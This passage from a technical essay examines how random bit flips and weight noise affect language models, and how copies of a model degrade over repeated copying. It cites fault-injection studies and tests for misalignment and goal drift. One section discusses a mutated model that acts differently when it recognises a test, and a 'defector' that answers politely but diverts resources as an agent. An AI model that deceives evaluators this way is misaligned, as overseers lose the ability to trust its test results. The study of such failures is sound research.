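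EMERGE also tests capability, and flags a model if its capability score falls by more than five percentage points while its misbehaviour increases. Ministral-3-14B, the model type with the largest average increase in misbehaviour, had lost 6.7 points, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability. Mutation experiments need the same check. EMERGE scores answers instead of actions, so it would miss a defector that answers questions politely but diverts resources when it works as an agent.

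### Preference tests and long tasks

Preference tests come closer to measuring ends. Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, and assume that a model prefers x to y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. An experimenter could fit these values for the original and for a mutant, and look for outcomes that moved up or down the ranking. A mutant with new preferences might still never act on them, as Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest, while a change in how the model acts could leave its stated preferences intact. The outcome that a defector pursues might also be missing from the list.

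Long agent tasks test action directly. *Technical Report* (2025) introduced a simulation in which a model manages a stock portfolio for a stated goal while messages press it to pursue another. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated it with newer models and scored the drift from the goal at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B) ÷ T,

where A is the money in stocks that serve the goal, B the money in stocks that work against it, and T the whole budget. An agent with 80% in the first kind and 20% in the second scores 0.2. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at essentially zero. But several of the same models drifted when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini and could read its record of drifting.

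Competence affects this score too. An agent that leaves all its money uninvested scores 0.5, halfway to complete drift, though it may just be confused. In a version where the goal changed partway, many models that took over from GPT-4o-mini put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count that as drift, but it could equally be poor execution. The task would also miss a mutant whose new aim has nothing to do with profits or emissions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes it easier to tell incompetence from drift by testing capability before altering the environment and the goals. It also looks for signs of goals in the model's internal activity.

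### Hard cases

Random noise can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. Such a model keeps its skills and helps whoever asks, but it does not seek harm when nobody asks for it. It counts as degraded because it has lost a restraint without gaining a new goal. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found the reverse pattern after training a model on risky financial advice. It gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but a standard test with harmful requests showed no strong effect. A poorly designed score may not distinguish the two patterns. For four of EMERGE's eight behaviours, refusing counts as a good answer, so lost refusals alone would raise the misalignment score. Domingues and colleagues therefore also report refusals separately.

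A model that switches from English to fluent French has kept its skills and goals. The change makes it worse for a user who reads only English but is otherwise nearly neutral. The usual instructions for the coherence judge, which *Conditional misalignment* (2026) prints in full, reserve a score of zero for text that is "not even valid English". A judge that followed them literally would discard every answer, and an experimenter could record a working model as broken.

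Random harmful answers are harder to classify, because the average rate of harm can be the same as in a goal-changed model. Hägele and colleagues split a model's errors into consistent errors (bias) and random errors (variance). In the simplest version, with squared errors, a model that gives a harmful answer with probability p has an error of p, with p² from bias and p(1 − p) from variance. If each question has a 30% chance of getting a harmful answer, the error is 0.3 and 70% of it is random. A model that always answers the same 30% of questions harmfully, and never the rest, also has an error of 0.3 on average, but none of it is random.

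The random model is degraded. The consistent one might have a new goal, or it might just be wrong about one subject, so an experimenter would still have to check whether its harmful answers serve a common goal. Varied answers can also mislead, since a defector that steals money by a different method each time still has a single goal.

The clearest goal-changed model plans as well as before but consistently works for the opposite of its former aim. Reversing the sign of an explicitly stored goal could produce such a model. But context can also reverse an intact model's behaviour. Menon and colleagues had agents maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their instructions, telling them to minimise emissions instead. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning mode, consistently kept pursuing profit. To attribute a reversal to a mutation, an experimenter would have to start the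 mutant and the original with the same empty context and repeat the task many times.

The last case is a model whose goals have changed but that behaves normally when tested. It meets all four conditions, because they concern its behaviour in general, not only during tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that earlier studies found leading models can tell tests from real use well above chance, and that making a model more or less aware of a test can change how safely it behaves, although the effects vary and are sometimes small. A mutation would therefore have to make the new goal depend on the ability to recognise a test, but would not have to create that ability. Anyone running many copies of one model can give the original the same real work as a suspect copy and compare their behaviour, without relying on prompts that look like tests.

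## What a single flipped bit does

Most random bit flips in a language model's weights make no measurable difference, but a few destroy the model. How many are destructive depends mainly on the number format. The largest experiments report averages over many flips, so working out how many mutations are neutral, degrading or destructive takes some extra arithmetic.

### Two large experiments

Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million errors, mostly into versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon3 with 7 to 8 billion weights. Performance fell by an average of 2.28%. That average includes double flips in weights and both single and double flips in activations. The activation flips did less harm. The largest loss, 13.09%, came from double flips in the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Falcon3-7B lost 9.36% on the same problems. Size made no clear difference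 among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

Huang and colleagues flipped one bit at a time in three models stored in FP16: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight chat model and Google's Gemma-7B. They tested thirteen tasks, with ten random flips per question. The table gives average accuracy across the three models on seven of the tasks, for errors that began while the model was reading the question.

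| Task | Intact | One flip in an activation | One flip in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science, multiple choice) | 76.3% | 75.7% | 74.9% |
| OpenBookQA (science, multiple choice) | 76.2% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| WinoGrande (common sense, two options) | 62.8% | 61.9% | 62.3% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 61.2% | 60.4% | 59.3% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 23.3% | 22.3% | 21.6% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 42.4% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
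| MBPP (writing code) | 36.4% | 35.2% | 34.5% |

Over all thirteen tasks, a flip in a weight lowered average accuracy from 59.2% to 57.7%, a relative loss of 2.6%.

Errors damaged long answers more than multiple-choice ones in both studies. A model can often still rank the right option highest when its probabilities are slightly off, but in a long answer each wrong token influences the ones after it. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a plus sign became a minus sign in the second step of a calculation, and the final answer was wrong. Even so, models that wrote out their reasoning withstood errors better than models told to give only the final number, because they sometimes recovered from a wrong token.

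### How one wrong weight spreads

Write xᵢⱼ for input j of token i, and wⱼₖ for the weight that connects input j to output k. A layer calculates

yᵢₖ = xᵢ₁w₁ₖ + xᵢ₂w₂ₖ + xᵢ₃w₃ₖ + …

If a flip changes the single weight wⱼₖ by δ, output k changes by xᵢⱼ × δ for every token i, and the layer's other outputs stay correct. The error therefore fills one column of the output matrix, which has one row per token and one column per output. In Sun and colleagues' example, the column filled with extreme values, and the error spread to every output of the next layer because each of those outputs was a sum that included the column.

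The error from a small flip spreads in the same way and makes every number in the next layer slightly wrong, but each of those numbers also depends on thousands of correct ones.

Normalisation absorbs moderate errors too, but not enormous ones. Before each major step, a typical language model divides the numbers that represent a token by their root mean square. Take a token with 4,096 numbers of typical size 1. If an error changes one of them to 2, the other 4,095 shrink by only 0.04%. If the error changes it to 1,000, the others shrink to about a sixteenth of their proper size. If it changes it to a million, the others shrink almost to zero, and the model loses nearly all the information it had computed about that token. An enormous error also persists, because each block of layers adds its results to a running total that all later blocks use.

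Huang and colleagues found signs of recovery when they injected errors at different depths. On the science questions, Phi scored between 81.3% and 82.2% when the error was in any of its first 29 blocks, and about 80.3% when it was in one of the last three, where fewer layers remain in which to recover. Layers that turn a short list of numbers into a longer one diluted errors, while layers that compress a long list concentrated them. The most sensitive part was the down-projection, the compressing layer at the end of each block. But these errors were in activations, so the results by depth are only a rough guide to inherited damage.

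A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. A flip in an unused expert has no effect. Huang and colleagues' weight flips lowered the score of a mixture-of-experts version of Phi by 0.7 percentage points on the science questions, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary version. In Sun and colleagues' tests, however, a mixture-of-experts model was slightly more fragile than an ordinary one on multiple-choice questions, though sturdier on long answers. The two studies used different models, and Sun and colleagues' was much smaller.

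Damage to the router is more serious. Flipping two bits there changed the choice of experts in 78.6% of Sun and colleagues' trials, and 47.4% of those trials produced at least one different token. Translation quality still fell by only about 2%. The router also holds less than 0.1% of the weights in the model that Huang and colleagues tested, so a random flip is unlikely to hit it.

### Garbled answers and the top exponent bit

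Sun and colleagues sorted wrong answers to the maths problems into garbled ones, which contain repeated or meaningless tokens, and subtly wrong ones, which read normally but contain a mistake. After double flips in weights, 13.28% of outputs were garbled, compared with about 1% after flips in activations. Most of Qwen's wrong answers after weight flips were garbled, while most of Falcon's were subtly wrong. Some of the subtly wrong answers may be ordinary mistakes, because the study counts every answer that differs from the reference, even if the intact model would also have got it wrong.

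Flipping the top exponent bit caused more of both types than flipping any other bit. Flips that changed only fraction bits produced no garbled answers. This fits BF16 arithmetic, where only a flip of the top exponent bit can make a normal weight enormous.

Qwen's 13.09% loss on the maths problems is close to the 12.5% chance that a double flip includes the top exponent bit. We would expect this if nearly every hit on that bit destroyed the model and other flips did almost nothing. Falcon's smaller loss shows that some models survive some of these hits. Sun and colleagues suggest that Falcon's weights are more widely spread, which may make the jump caused by a flip smaller in comparison.

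Results from Huang and colleagues provide a second check. Phi's average score over the thirteen tasks was 65.54% when intact, 63.97% after single flips in weights, and 61.92% after double flips in one weight. They describe the difference between single and double flips as slight, but the loss grew about 2.3 times, from 1.57 points to 3.62. A double flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit.

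Models compressed to integers have no exponent bits in their weights. In tests by Sun and colleagues, 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly 100% of their performance after double flips. In *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (2025), Chen, Tan and colleagues protected the exponent bits of floating-point models and trained the models to correct errors. With both measures, the older model GPT-2 predicted text much better under bit flips than an unprotected copy did. This result is consistent with exponent bits being important, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from protecting them and how much came from the extra training.

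In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied 19 image classifiers and estimated that 40% to 50% of a model's weights could each cut accuracy by more than 10% through a single bit flip. The estimate counts a weight as vulnerable if flipping one particular bit does this damage, even if flipping its other bits is harmless. If each vulnerable 32-bit weight has only one such bit, a random flip has a 1.3% to 1.6% chance of hitting one.

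### Rare lethal bits in 8-bit models

Compressing a model's weights to integers removes the most common way to destroy it, but some single flips can still do so. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, looked for these by randomly flipping bits in 8-bit weights, each with a probability of 3 in 10,000. They measured the damage with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

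Liu and Chen's smallest model, Meta's OPT-125M, has about 85 million weights in the layers they tested, so each trial contained roughly 200,000 flips. The model collapsed in 26 of 500 trials. In the others it got only slightly worse, with a perplexity of about 30 instead of 25. Liu and Chen traced some of the collapses to a single bit by repeatedly halving the set of suspect flips.

Two of the worst collapses involved different bits but the same input (number 706 of 768) to the same layer. Most inputs to that layer were between −0.2 and 0.2, while this one was about 6. The error a flip causes in a weight is multiplied by the weight's input, so the same error changes the layer's output about 30 times as much with an input of 6 as with an input of 0.2.

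Liu and Chen then confirmed one lethal bit in each of three models, in each case the top bit of an 8-bit integer. Flipping it raised perplexity from 25 to 2,480 in OPT-125M, from 5.2 to 21,800 in Llama-2-7B and from 6.1 to 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. In both of the larger models, the damaged weight stayed within its normal range but was connected to the layer's largest input, which in Qwen reached 141. If the flip changed the weight by 0.1, an input of 0.2 would produce an error of 0.02, but an input of 141 would produce an error of about 14.

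An experiment with a protective method supports this explanation. Liu and Chen mathematically rotated each layer's inputs, which spread the large values over many inputs, and adjusted the weights so that an intact model gave practically the same results. They repeated 1,000 trials on each of four larger models with the same random seeds. None of the rotated models collapsed, although some of the unrotated ones had.

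These trials also give a rough estimate of how many lethal bits a model has. If each bit flips with probability p and K bits are lethal on their own, a trial avoids all of them with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, or about e^(−pK). If a share c of trials collapses, then

K ≈ −ln(1 − c) ÷ p.

For Qwen2.5-7B, c is 0.034 and p is 0.0003, so K is about 115. The last two columns of the table show this calculation for each model.

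| Model | Flips per trial | Trials that collapsed | Estimated lethal bits | Chance that one flip is lethal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | about 200,000 | 5.2% | 180 | 1 in 4 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 860,000 | 0.2% | 7 | 1 in 430 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 3 | 1 in 2.3 billion |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 3 | 1 in 16 billion |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | 115 | 1 in 450 million |

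The figures for the two Llama models are each based on a single collapse in 1,000 trials and could easily be several times too high or too low. The formula also assumes that one bit caused each collapse, although every trial included many other flips. That assumption is doubtful for Llama-3.2-1B, whose highest perplexity was 153, only a little above the threshold of 100 that Liu and Chen used for the four larger models. Even so, the estimates explain how Sun and colleagues could find 8-bit models almost immune. If only 1 bit in 450 million can cause a collapse, 13 million injections would probably miss every such bit.

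A complete 8-bit file is more fragile than the table suggests, because Liu and Chen flipped bits only in the integers, not in the shared scales. Their format has one 32-bit scale for each output, so in a layer with 4,096 inputs, about one stored bit in 33,000 is the top exponent bit of a scale. If most flips of those bits make the model collapse, the scales are thousands of times more likely to cause a collapse than the integers. Any part of the model left in a 16-bit format also has that format's risks.

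### Weights that a model cannot lose

A few weights, called super weights, are so important that a model fails without them. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that removing just one can multiply a model's perplexity by about a thousand and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test by setting the known super weights of five models to zero.

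| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy on easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

In five other models, setting the two largest weights to zero had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not every model suffers this kind of collapse. But they chose the weights by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that produce unusually large activations. The newer models may therefore have super weights that Subramanian and colleagues missed.

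*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin et al., 2026) reports a similar weakness in whole units, where switching off 3 to 10 carefully chosen ones was enough to destroy a model's ability to use language. Almost all of these units were in down-projection layers, where the activation errors Huang and colleagues studied also did the most damage.

A random flip is very unlikely to hit a super weight. In BF16, five of the 16 possible flips either delete a typical weight or make it enormous, so six super weights would add about 30 lethal bits to a 7-billion-weight model, which has 7 billion top exponent bits, one per weight. Super weights therefore add almost nothing to the rate of destructive mutations in a 16-bit file, though they matter for understanding how a model works.

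Even bits chosen for the damage they might do often do little when flipped. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used five methods to choose bits in three 8-bit models. Each method picked 64 bits per model, and the researchers flipped them one at a time. In 747 of the 960 tests, the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. Gemma-2-2B lost more than that in only 5 of its 320 tests. The study didn't test random flips for comparison, but they should do even less damage.

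### What an average hides

An average loss of 2% could mean that every copy is 2% worse, or that 49 copies out of 50 are unharmed and one is dead. If a share d of copies is destroyed and a share g is degraded, with an average loss L among the degraded copies, then

average loss = d + g × L.

Both cases give 0.02, and so does a mixture in which 1% of copies are destroyed and another 10% perform 10% worse. An operator would hardly notice the damage in the first case. In the second, a short test of each copy would find the destroyed ones.

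For 16-bit models, the evidence suggests that a flip ruins a few copies and leaves most healthy, because the damage depends so heavily on whether the top exponent bit flipped. It would be easy to check this by running the same full test on each mutant and plotting the scores. Huang and colleagues chose new random flips for every question, so they measured how often a flip spoils an answer, but not how one damaged model performs over a whole test. Sun and colleagues report averages rather than a score for each mutant.

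Multiple-choice scores can fail to show that a model is ruined. OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of easy science questions correctly after losing its two super weights, although its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold. In these tests, the model only has to give the correct answer a higher probability than a few fixed alternatives, so it may still score well when it can no longer write a sentence.

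Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem. One of their methods found 64 bits in Llama-2-7B, and 61 of them, each flipped alone, raised perplexity above 1,000. Only one of the 64 flips cut accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU by half or more. The intact model scored 47.1%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. A completely broken model that guessed would therefore lose only 47% of the original accuracy, just short of half. In 60 of the 64 cases, the damaged model's first choice was something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions.

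For at least 14 of the bits that another method picked in Llama-2-7B, flipping the bit took away less than a tenth of the model's accuracy but made it give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions. An operator who looked only at the accuracy score would have judged these mutations nearly neutral.

### Estimating the shares

One random flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, so about 6% is a reasonable upper limit on the share of flips that are destructive for that reason. On the four maths and coding tasks, where guessing doesn't help, Huang and colleagues' weight flips removed 6.0% of the models' combined accuracy, about what we would expect if every flip of the top exponent bit reduced accuracy to zero and other flips had no effect.

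The match is partly luck. Scores fell by only 3.2% on GSM8K but by 9.9% on HumanEval, so other flips must sometimes harm code. Accuracy on ARC's science questions fell by 1.4 percentage points, rather than the 3.2 expected if 6.25% of copies had been reduced to guessing among four options. That drop corresponds to about 2.7% of copies destroyed, or 1.8% if a destroyed copy scores zero. A range of 2% to 6% covers these results.

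| Where the flip occurs | Destroyed | Degraded | Neutral on skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point weight | about 2% to 6% | perhaps a few per cent, more for long tasks | roughly 90% or more |
| 8-bit integer weight | between 1 in 4 million and 1 in 16 billion | usually too little to measure | nearly all |

The destructive share for 16-bit weights is the best-supported estimate, because the arithmetic of the format and two separate studies give similar values. The degraded share is little more than a guess, because the published averages do not separate mild damage from rare collapse. Huang and colleagues picked a part of the model before picking a weight within it, so small parts, such as normalisation layers, may have received more flips than their size warrants. "Neutral" here covers only skills such as maths, coding and answering questions, since neither Huang and colleagues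 nor Sun and colleagues tested the damaged models' goals.

### A change of language

One result suggests an error can change a model's behaviour without simply degrading it. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's model sometimes switched from English to Chinese, the two main languages in its training text, after an injected fault. They do not report how often this happened, whether the faults were in weights or activations, or whether the Chinese answers were correct.

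The model had already learned Chinese in training, so the fault apparently switched it from one learned behaviour to another. A single flip might change other behaviours in the same way, but only if the model had already learned the alternative in training.

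## Noise across all the weights and the edge of the stable region

A language model can tolerate small random changes to all its weights, but its scores collapse once the changes exceed a certain size. The stable region is the range of changes below that size. Its width matters for a population of copies because inherited errors add up, and a copy whose errors have been harmless so far could be close to the edge without anyone noticing.

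### A walk in a random direction

To look for the edge, an experimenter draws one random number from a normal distribution for each weight. This list of numbers, d, is a direction in weight space. If w is the list of original weights, the experimenter tests the models

w, w + 0.001d, w + 0.002d, w + 0.003d, …

These models lie on a straight line leading away from the original, and the coefficient of d is the noise scale σ. Repeating the process with a new d shows whether the first direction was typical.

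In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, an earlier version of their paper on basin-like landscapes, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested models at points along such lines on basic language ability, maths, coding and harmful requests. The models performed almost identically inside the stable region and lost all their capabilities outside it. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 0.88 when the model was intact to 0 at σ = 0.006, which is 30% of a typical weight of 0.02.

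The edge of the stable region is in a different place for each ability. Chen and colleagues found that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, creates a wide region for basic ability. Later training creates smaller regions inside it for maths, coding and safety. As the weights move outwards, the model should therefore lose its specialised training first, and it may stop refusing harmful requests while it can still write.

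A stricter test also gives a smaller stable region. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of weight space around a trained network in two ways. The loose region includes every network that still has low error on a dataset, while the strict region includes only those whose output probabilities stay close to the original's, for example within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01. A network can leave the strict region but stay in the loose one, just as a compressed model can change many answers and keep its accuracy.

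### How far the 99% result reaches

Chen and colleagues found, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at σ = 0.01. This result covers only one model and one score. Up to a tenth of directions could still change the score, and the result gives no information about what the models in those directions would be like. If a million copies each drifted in a separate random direction, the score could change in as many as 100,000 of them.

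A ruined model can also keep the same safety score. The coding score has already fallen to zero at σ = 0.006, and a model that writes nonsense gives no useful help with a harmful request, so it would count as safe under some scoring rules.

The noise scale is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues give the size of the stable region as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another, and only 0.003 fits the coding scores.

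### Random directions and the worst direction

Noise with σ = 0.005 moves a 7-billion-weight model a total distance of about 418, but this movement is spread over 7 billion dimensions. Along any one direction picked in advance, the model typically moves only 0.005. Even if moving a distance of 1 in that direction would break the model, the noise would hardly move it that way.

An experimenter can find a harmful direction by reversing the method used in training: calculating how each weight affects the error, then changing all the weights in the way that raises the error fastest. Chen and colleagues found that a model moved in the worst direction fails almost at once, but they also proved that a wide stable region in random directions limits how quickly moving in the worst direction can harm the model.

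Liu and Chen found an extreme example in the 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, where flipping a single bit made the model collapse even though it probably moved the weights by a distance of less than 1. Noise with σ = 0.001 moves the weights of a model that size by about 84 and does little damage.

The shape of the error around a trained network explains the contrast. For small changes, the error rises by about

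½ × (λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + λ₃z₃² + …),

where z₁ is how far the network moves along the first of a set of perpendicular directions, and λ₁ is how sharply the error curves upwards in that direction. Earlier studies found a small number of large λ values and a very large number close to zero. Tang, Gu and colleagues, in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, report that in well-trained networks, including language models, the values follow a power law.

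Suppose that 100 directions are steep, with λ = 100, and that the other 7 billion are nearly flat, with λ = 0.000001. Noise with σ = 0.005 then raises the error by about 0.2 in total, with 0.13 coming from the steep directions and 0.09 from the flat ones. Moving the model 0.2 along a single steep direction raises the error by 2, nearly ten times as much, even though the noise moves the model about 2,000 times as far. These numbers are invented, but any network with a few steep directions and billions of flat ones will behave similarly.

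Storage errors are random, so random directions are a better guide to their effects than the worst direction is, except when a single bit flip makes one weight enormous or changes a weight with a very large input. The worst direction matters more for deliberate attacks and for further training, which moves the weights in directions that are far from random.

### Why scores stay flat and then fall

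Part of the flatness comes from tests that record only whether an answer is right. Before choosing a token, a model scores every candidate. Noise shifts these scores, but the choice stays the same until a different candidate has the highest score.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) works this out for the simplest case, in which a single table of weights W links inputs to answers. An input u gives answer j the score vⱼᵀWu, where vⱼ is the list of numbers that represents the answer. If the right answer leads a rival by a margin m, adding noise σE to the weights changes the lead to

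m + σ(v_right − v_rival)ᵀEu.

The added term is zero on average, so noise makes the lead more variable but doesn't change its average. If the noise is normally distributed, the term has standard deviation s = σ × |v_right − v_rival| × |u|, where the bars denote the length of a vector. The right answer stays ahead with probability Φ(m ÷ s).

This probability stays close to 1 while s is small compared with m. The table applies the formula to a single token and to a 200-token answer in which every token must be right. It assumes that each token has one rival and the same margin, and that mistakes are independent.

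| Noise (s) as a share of the margin | One token stays right | All 200 tokens stay right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.99997% | 99.99% |
| 25% | 99.997% | 99.4% |
| 33% | 99.9% | 76% |
| 40% | 99.4% | 29% |
| 50% | 97.7% | 1% |

Doubling the noise from 25% to 50% of the margin takes the long answer from almost always right to almost always wrong, while a single token is still right 98% of the time. The drop is steep because the long answer requires many correct choices in a row, not because anything changes suddenly inside the network. In real models the drop should be less steep, because margins vary and models sometimes recover from a wrong token. Deep networks also pass the noise through many layers, which can shrink the margin on average as well as make it vary.

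Likelihood, the probability a model gives to the correct text, has no such threshold. If noise lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.7, that token is still the most likely, so accuracy does not change. But the usual error measure, −ln(probability), rises from 0.11 to 0.36. In Chen and colleagues' models, likelihood scores decline smoothly with noise instead of staying flat and then dropping.

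Inside the stable region, noise is already changing the model, even though its score stays the same. The region is still useful to someone who depends on the answers, because an answer that stays right is as good as before.

### Redundancy and the size of the model

Large networks may also tolerate noise because they store much the same information many times. If 16 units each carry the same signal with an independent error, and the next layer averages them, the error falls to a quarter of its size (1 ÷ √16). A network with more units has room for more duplicates.

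Chen and colleagues found wider stable regions in larger models, as this explanation predicts. Wider layers usually have smaller weights, so noise of the same absolute scale is larger relative to the weights in a big model. The advantage of size would therefore probably look greater if the noise were measured relative to the weights.

Compressing a model's weights to fewer bits can also change how well it tolerates noise. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) added noise to the original and compressed versions of code-writing models from several families. As the noise grew, the original models began to fail while most of the compressed ones still performed fairly well, whether the noise was normally distributed or uniform. Among three CodeGen models, compression made those with 350 million and 6 billion weights more robust but the one with 2 billion less robust. The paper suggests that differences in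 the models' design or weight distribution may be responsible.

Larger networks tolerate noise better, but Sun and colleagues saw no clear difference under double bit flips among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. These results need not conflict, because the two experiments test different mutations. Duplicate units can average out many small, independent errors, since some are positive and others negative, but the error from one weight of 10³⁶ is still enormous after being divided by 16, or even by a million. Some flips produce infinity or NaN, which remain after averaging with ordinary numbers. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) identifies these values as a cause of abrupt failure because they spread through the rest of the network.

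The share of bits that can do this is also the same in every model, at one in 16 for 16-bit weights. If errors flip each stored bit at a fixed rate, a larger model is at a disadvantage, because one with 32 billion weights would have about 21 times as many flips as one with 1.5 billion.

### Does longer training widen the region?

Training itself is noisy. Each adjustment uses a small random batch of examples, so the weights jitter as they approach a solution. This makes it hard to stay in a solution that works only at one exact setting, and favours flat areas, where nearby weight settings work about equally well. Many studies associate such areas with better performance on new examples. The process resembles the drift of RNA populations towards molecules with many functional neighbours, although it happens within a single network.

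Two sets of measurements suggest that longer training makes a model less tolerant of noise, contrary to the reasoning above. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) added noise of a fixed size to models pre-trained on different amounts of text. The more text a model had been trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Early in training, the intact model improved faster than the harm from noise grew, so the noisy copy improved too. With enough further training, the harm grew faster than the intact model improved, and the noisy copy got worse.

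*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) also tried noise proportional to each weight, replacing w with w + wσε instead of w + σε. It recorded the σ at which the model's error had risen by 0.5. This critical value mostly fell as networks became more complex, and it had a similar relation to the number of training steps. With absolute noise the pattern was less clear, probably because the size of the weights changed during training. Allowing a larger or smaller rise in error hardly changed the shapes of the curves.

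These studies measured perplexity or error, while Chen and colleagues identified stable regions mainly from task scores. Training could make the probabilities more fragile and still increase the margin between right and wrong answers, which would widen the stable region measured by task scores. Nobody has shown this directly. There is much stronger evidence that training creates stable regions for particular skills than that more training keeps widening them.

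### Errors that build up over many copyings

Suppose each copying adds fresh noise of scale 0.0001 to every weight. Independent errors partly cancel, so after n copyings the total noise scale is 0.0001 × √n. It reaches 0.001 after 100 copyings, 0.003 after 900 and 0.006 after 3,600. Chen and colleagues' coding scores imply that a lineage of Qwen2.5-7B would lose all its coding ability by the 3,600th copying. Doubling the noise takes four times as many copyings, so the decline is gradual. If every copying instead repeated the same errors, the noise would reach 0.006 after only 60 copyings.

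The errors in this example interact, meaning the harm from a new error depends on how many the file already contains. The next table compares them with independent errors, each of which lowers the score by the same small percentage. The interacting column uses the 200-token answer from the earlier table, with noise at 25% of the margin after 1,000 copyings. Both columns start from the same score at 1,000 copyings.

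| Copyings | Independent harm | Interacting harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 2,000 | 98.7% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 98.1% | 12% |
| 4,000 | 97.5% | 1% |

Suppose an operator tested the model after it had been copied 1,000 times and assumed that each copying did harm independently of the others. The operator would predict a loss of 2.5% by the 4,000th copying, but by then the model would be useless for long answers. Near the edge of a stable region, the combined harm from noise is greater than the separate effects would suggest, whereas in digital organisms combined mutations usually did less harm than their separate effects would suggest.

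The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original network gives an earlier warning than task scores. For small changes, it grows with the square of the noise scale, and so in proportion to the number of copyings. If it were 0.001 after 100 copyings, it would reach 0.01 after about 1,000. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, accuracy began to fall at a divergence of roughly 0.01, but the decline was gradual, so not every test shows a sudden drop.

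Real files accumulate bit flips. In a 16-bit file, one large error would almost always destroy the model before small errors moved it to the edge of the stable region. If 2% to 6% of flips are destructive, only 0.2% to 13% of lineages survive 100 flips. For a typical BF16 weight of 0.02, the root-mean-square change from flipping one bit is about 0.08, excluding the top exponent bit. A 7-billion-weight model would need about 10 million such flips to move as far as noise with σ = 0.003 would move it. A lineage could last that long only if somebody kept testing the copies and replacing the ruined ones.

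Small errors have more chance to accumulate in 8-bit files, because lethal flips are rare. If the largest weight in each group is 0.1, a random flip changes a weight by about 0.04, and it takes about 37 million flips to move the weights the same distance. Liu and Chen flipped 15.7 million bits in Qwen2.5-7B in each trial, which by this measure is equivalent to noise of about 0.002. The model avoided collapse in 96.6% of trials. The comparison is rough, because the flips changed only about 0.2% of the weights, while noise changes them all.

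At an error rate of one bit in 100 billion per copying, an 8-bit lineage would need about 66 million successive copyings to collect 37 million flips. Each copy would have to be made from the previous one, without anyone comparing the file with the original along the way. Errors do not add up across a million machines that load the same master file, because each machine's copy is only one copying away from it.

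## Random changes that make a model better at something

A random change can also raise a model's score. Experiments published in 2026 found that this happens often in some large models, although a classical result in biology implies that it should almost never happen in a network with billions of weights. Researchers disagree about how much the changed models really improve.

### Fisher's geometric model

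In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher described an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its traits. Fitness is highest at one point, the optimum, and falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

Suppose the optimum is at distance d, and let a be the part of the step that points straight towards it. The new squared distance is d² − 2da + r², so the mutation helps only if a is greater than r² ÷ 2d. A random step in n dimensions spreads over all of them, so a is zero on average, with a standard deviation of only r ÷ √n. The probability that the mutation helps is therefore

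P = 1 − Φ(r√n ÷ 2d),

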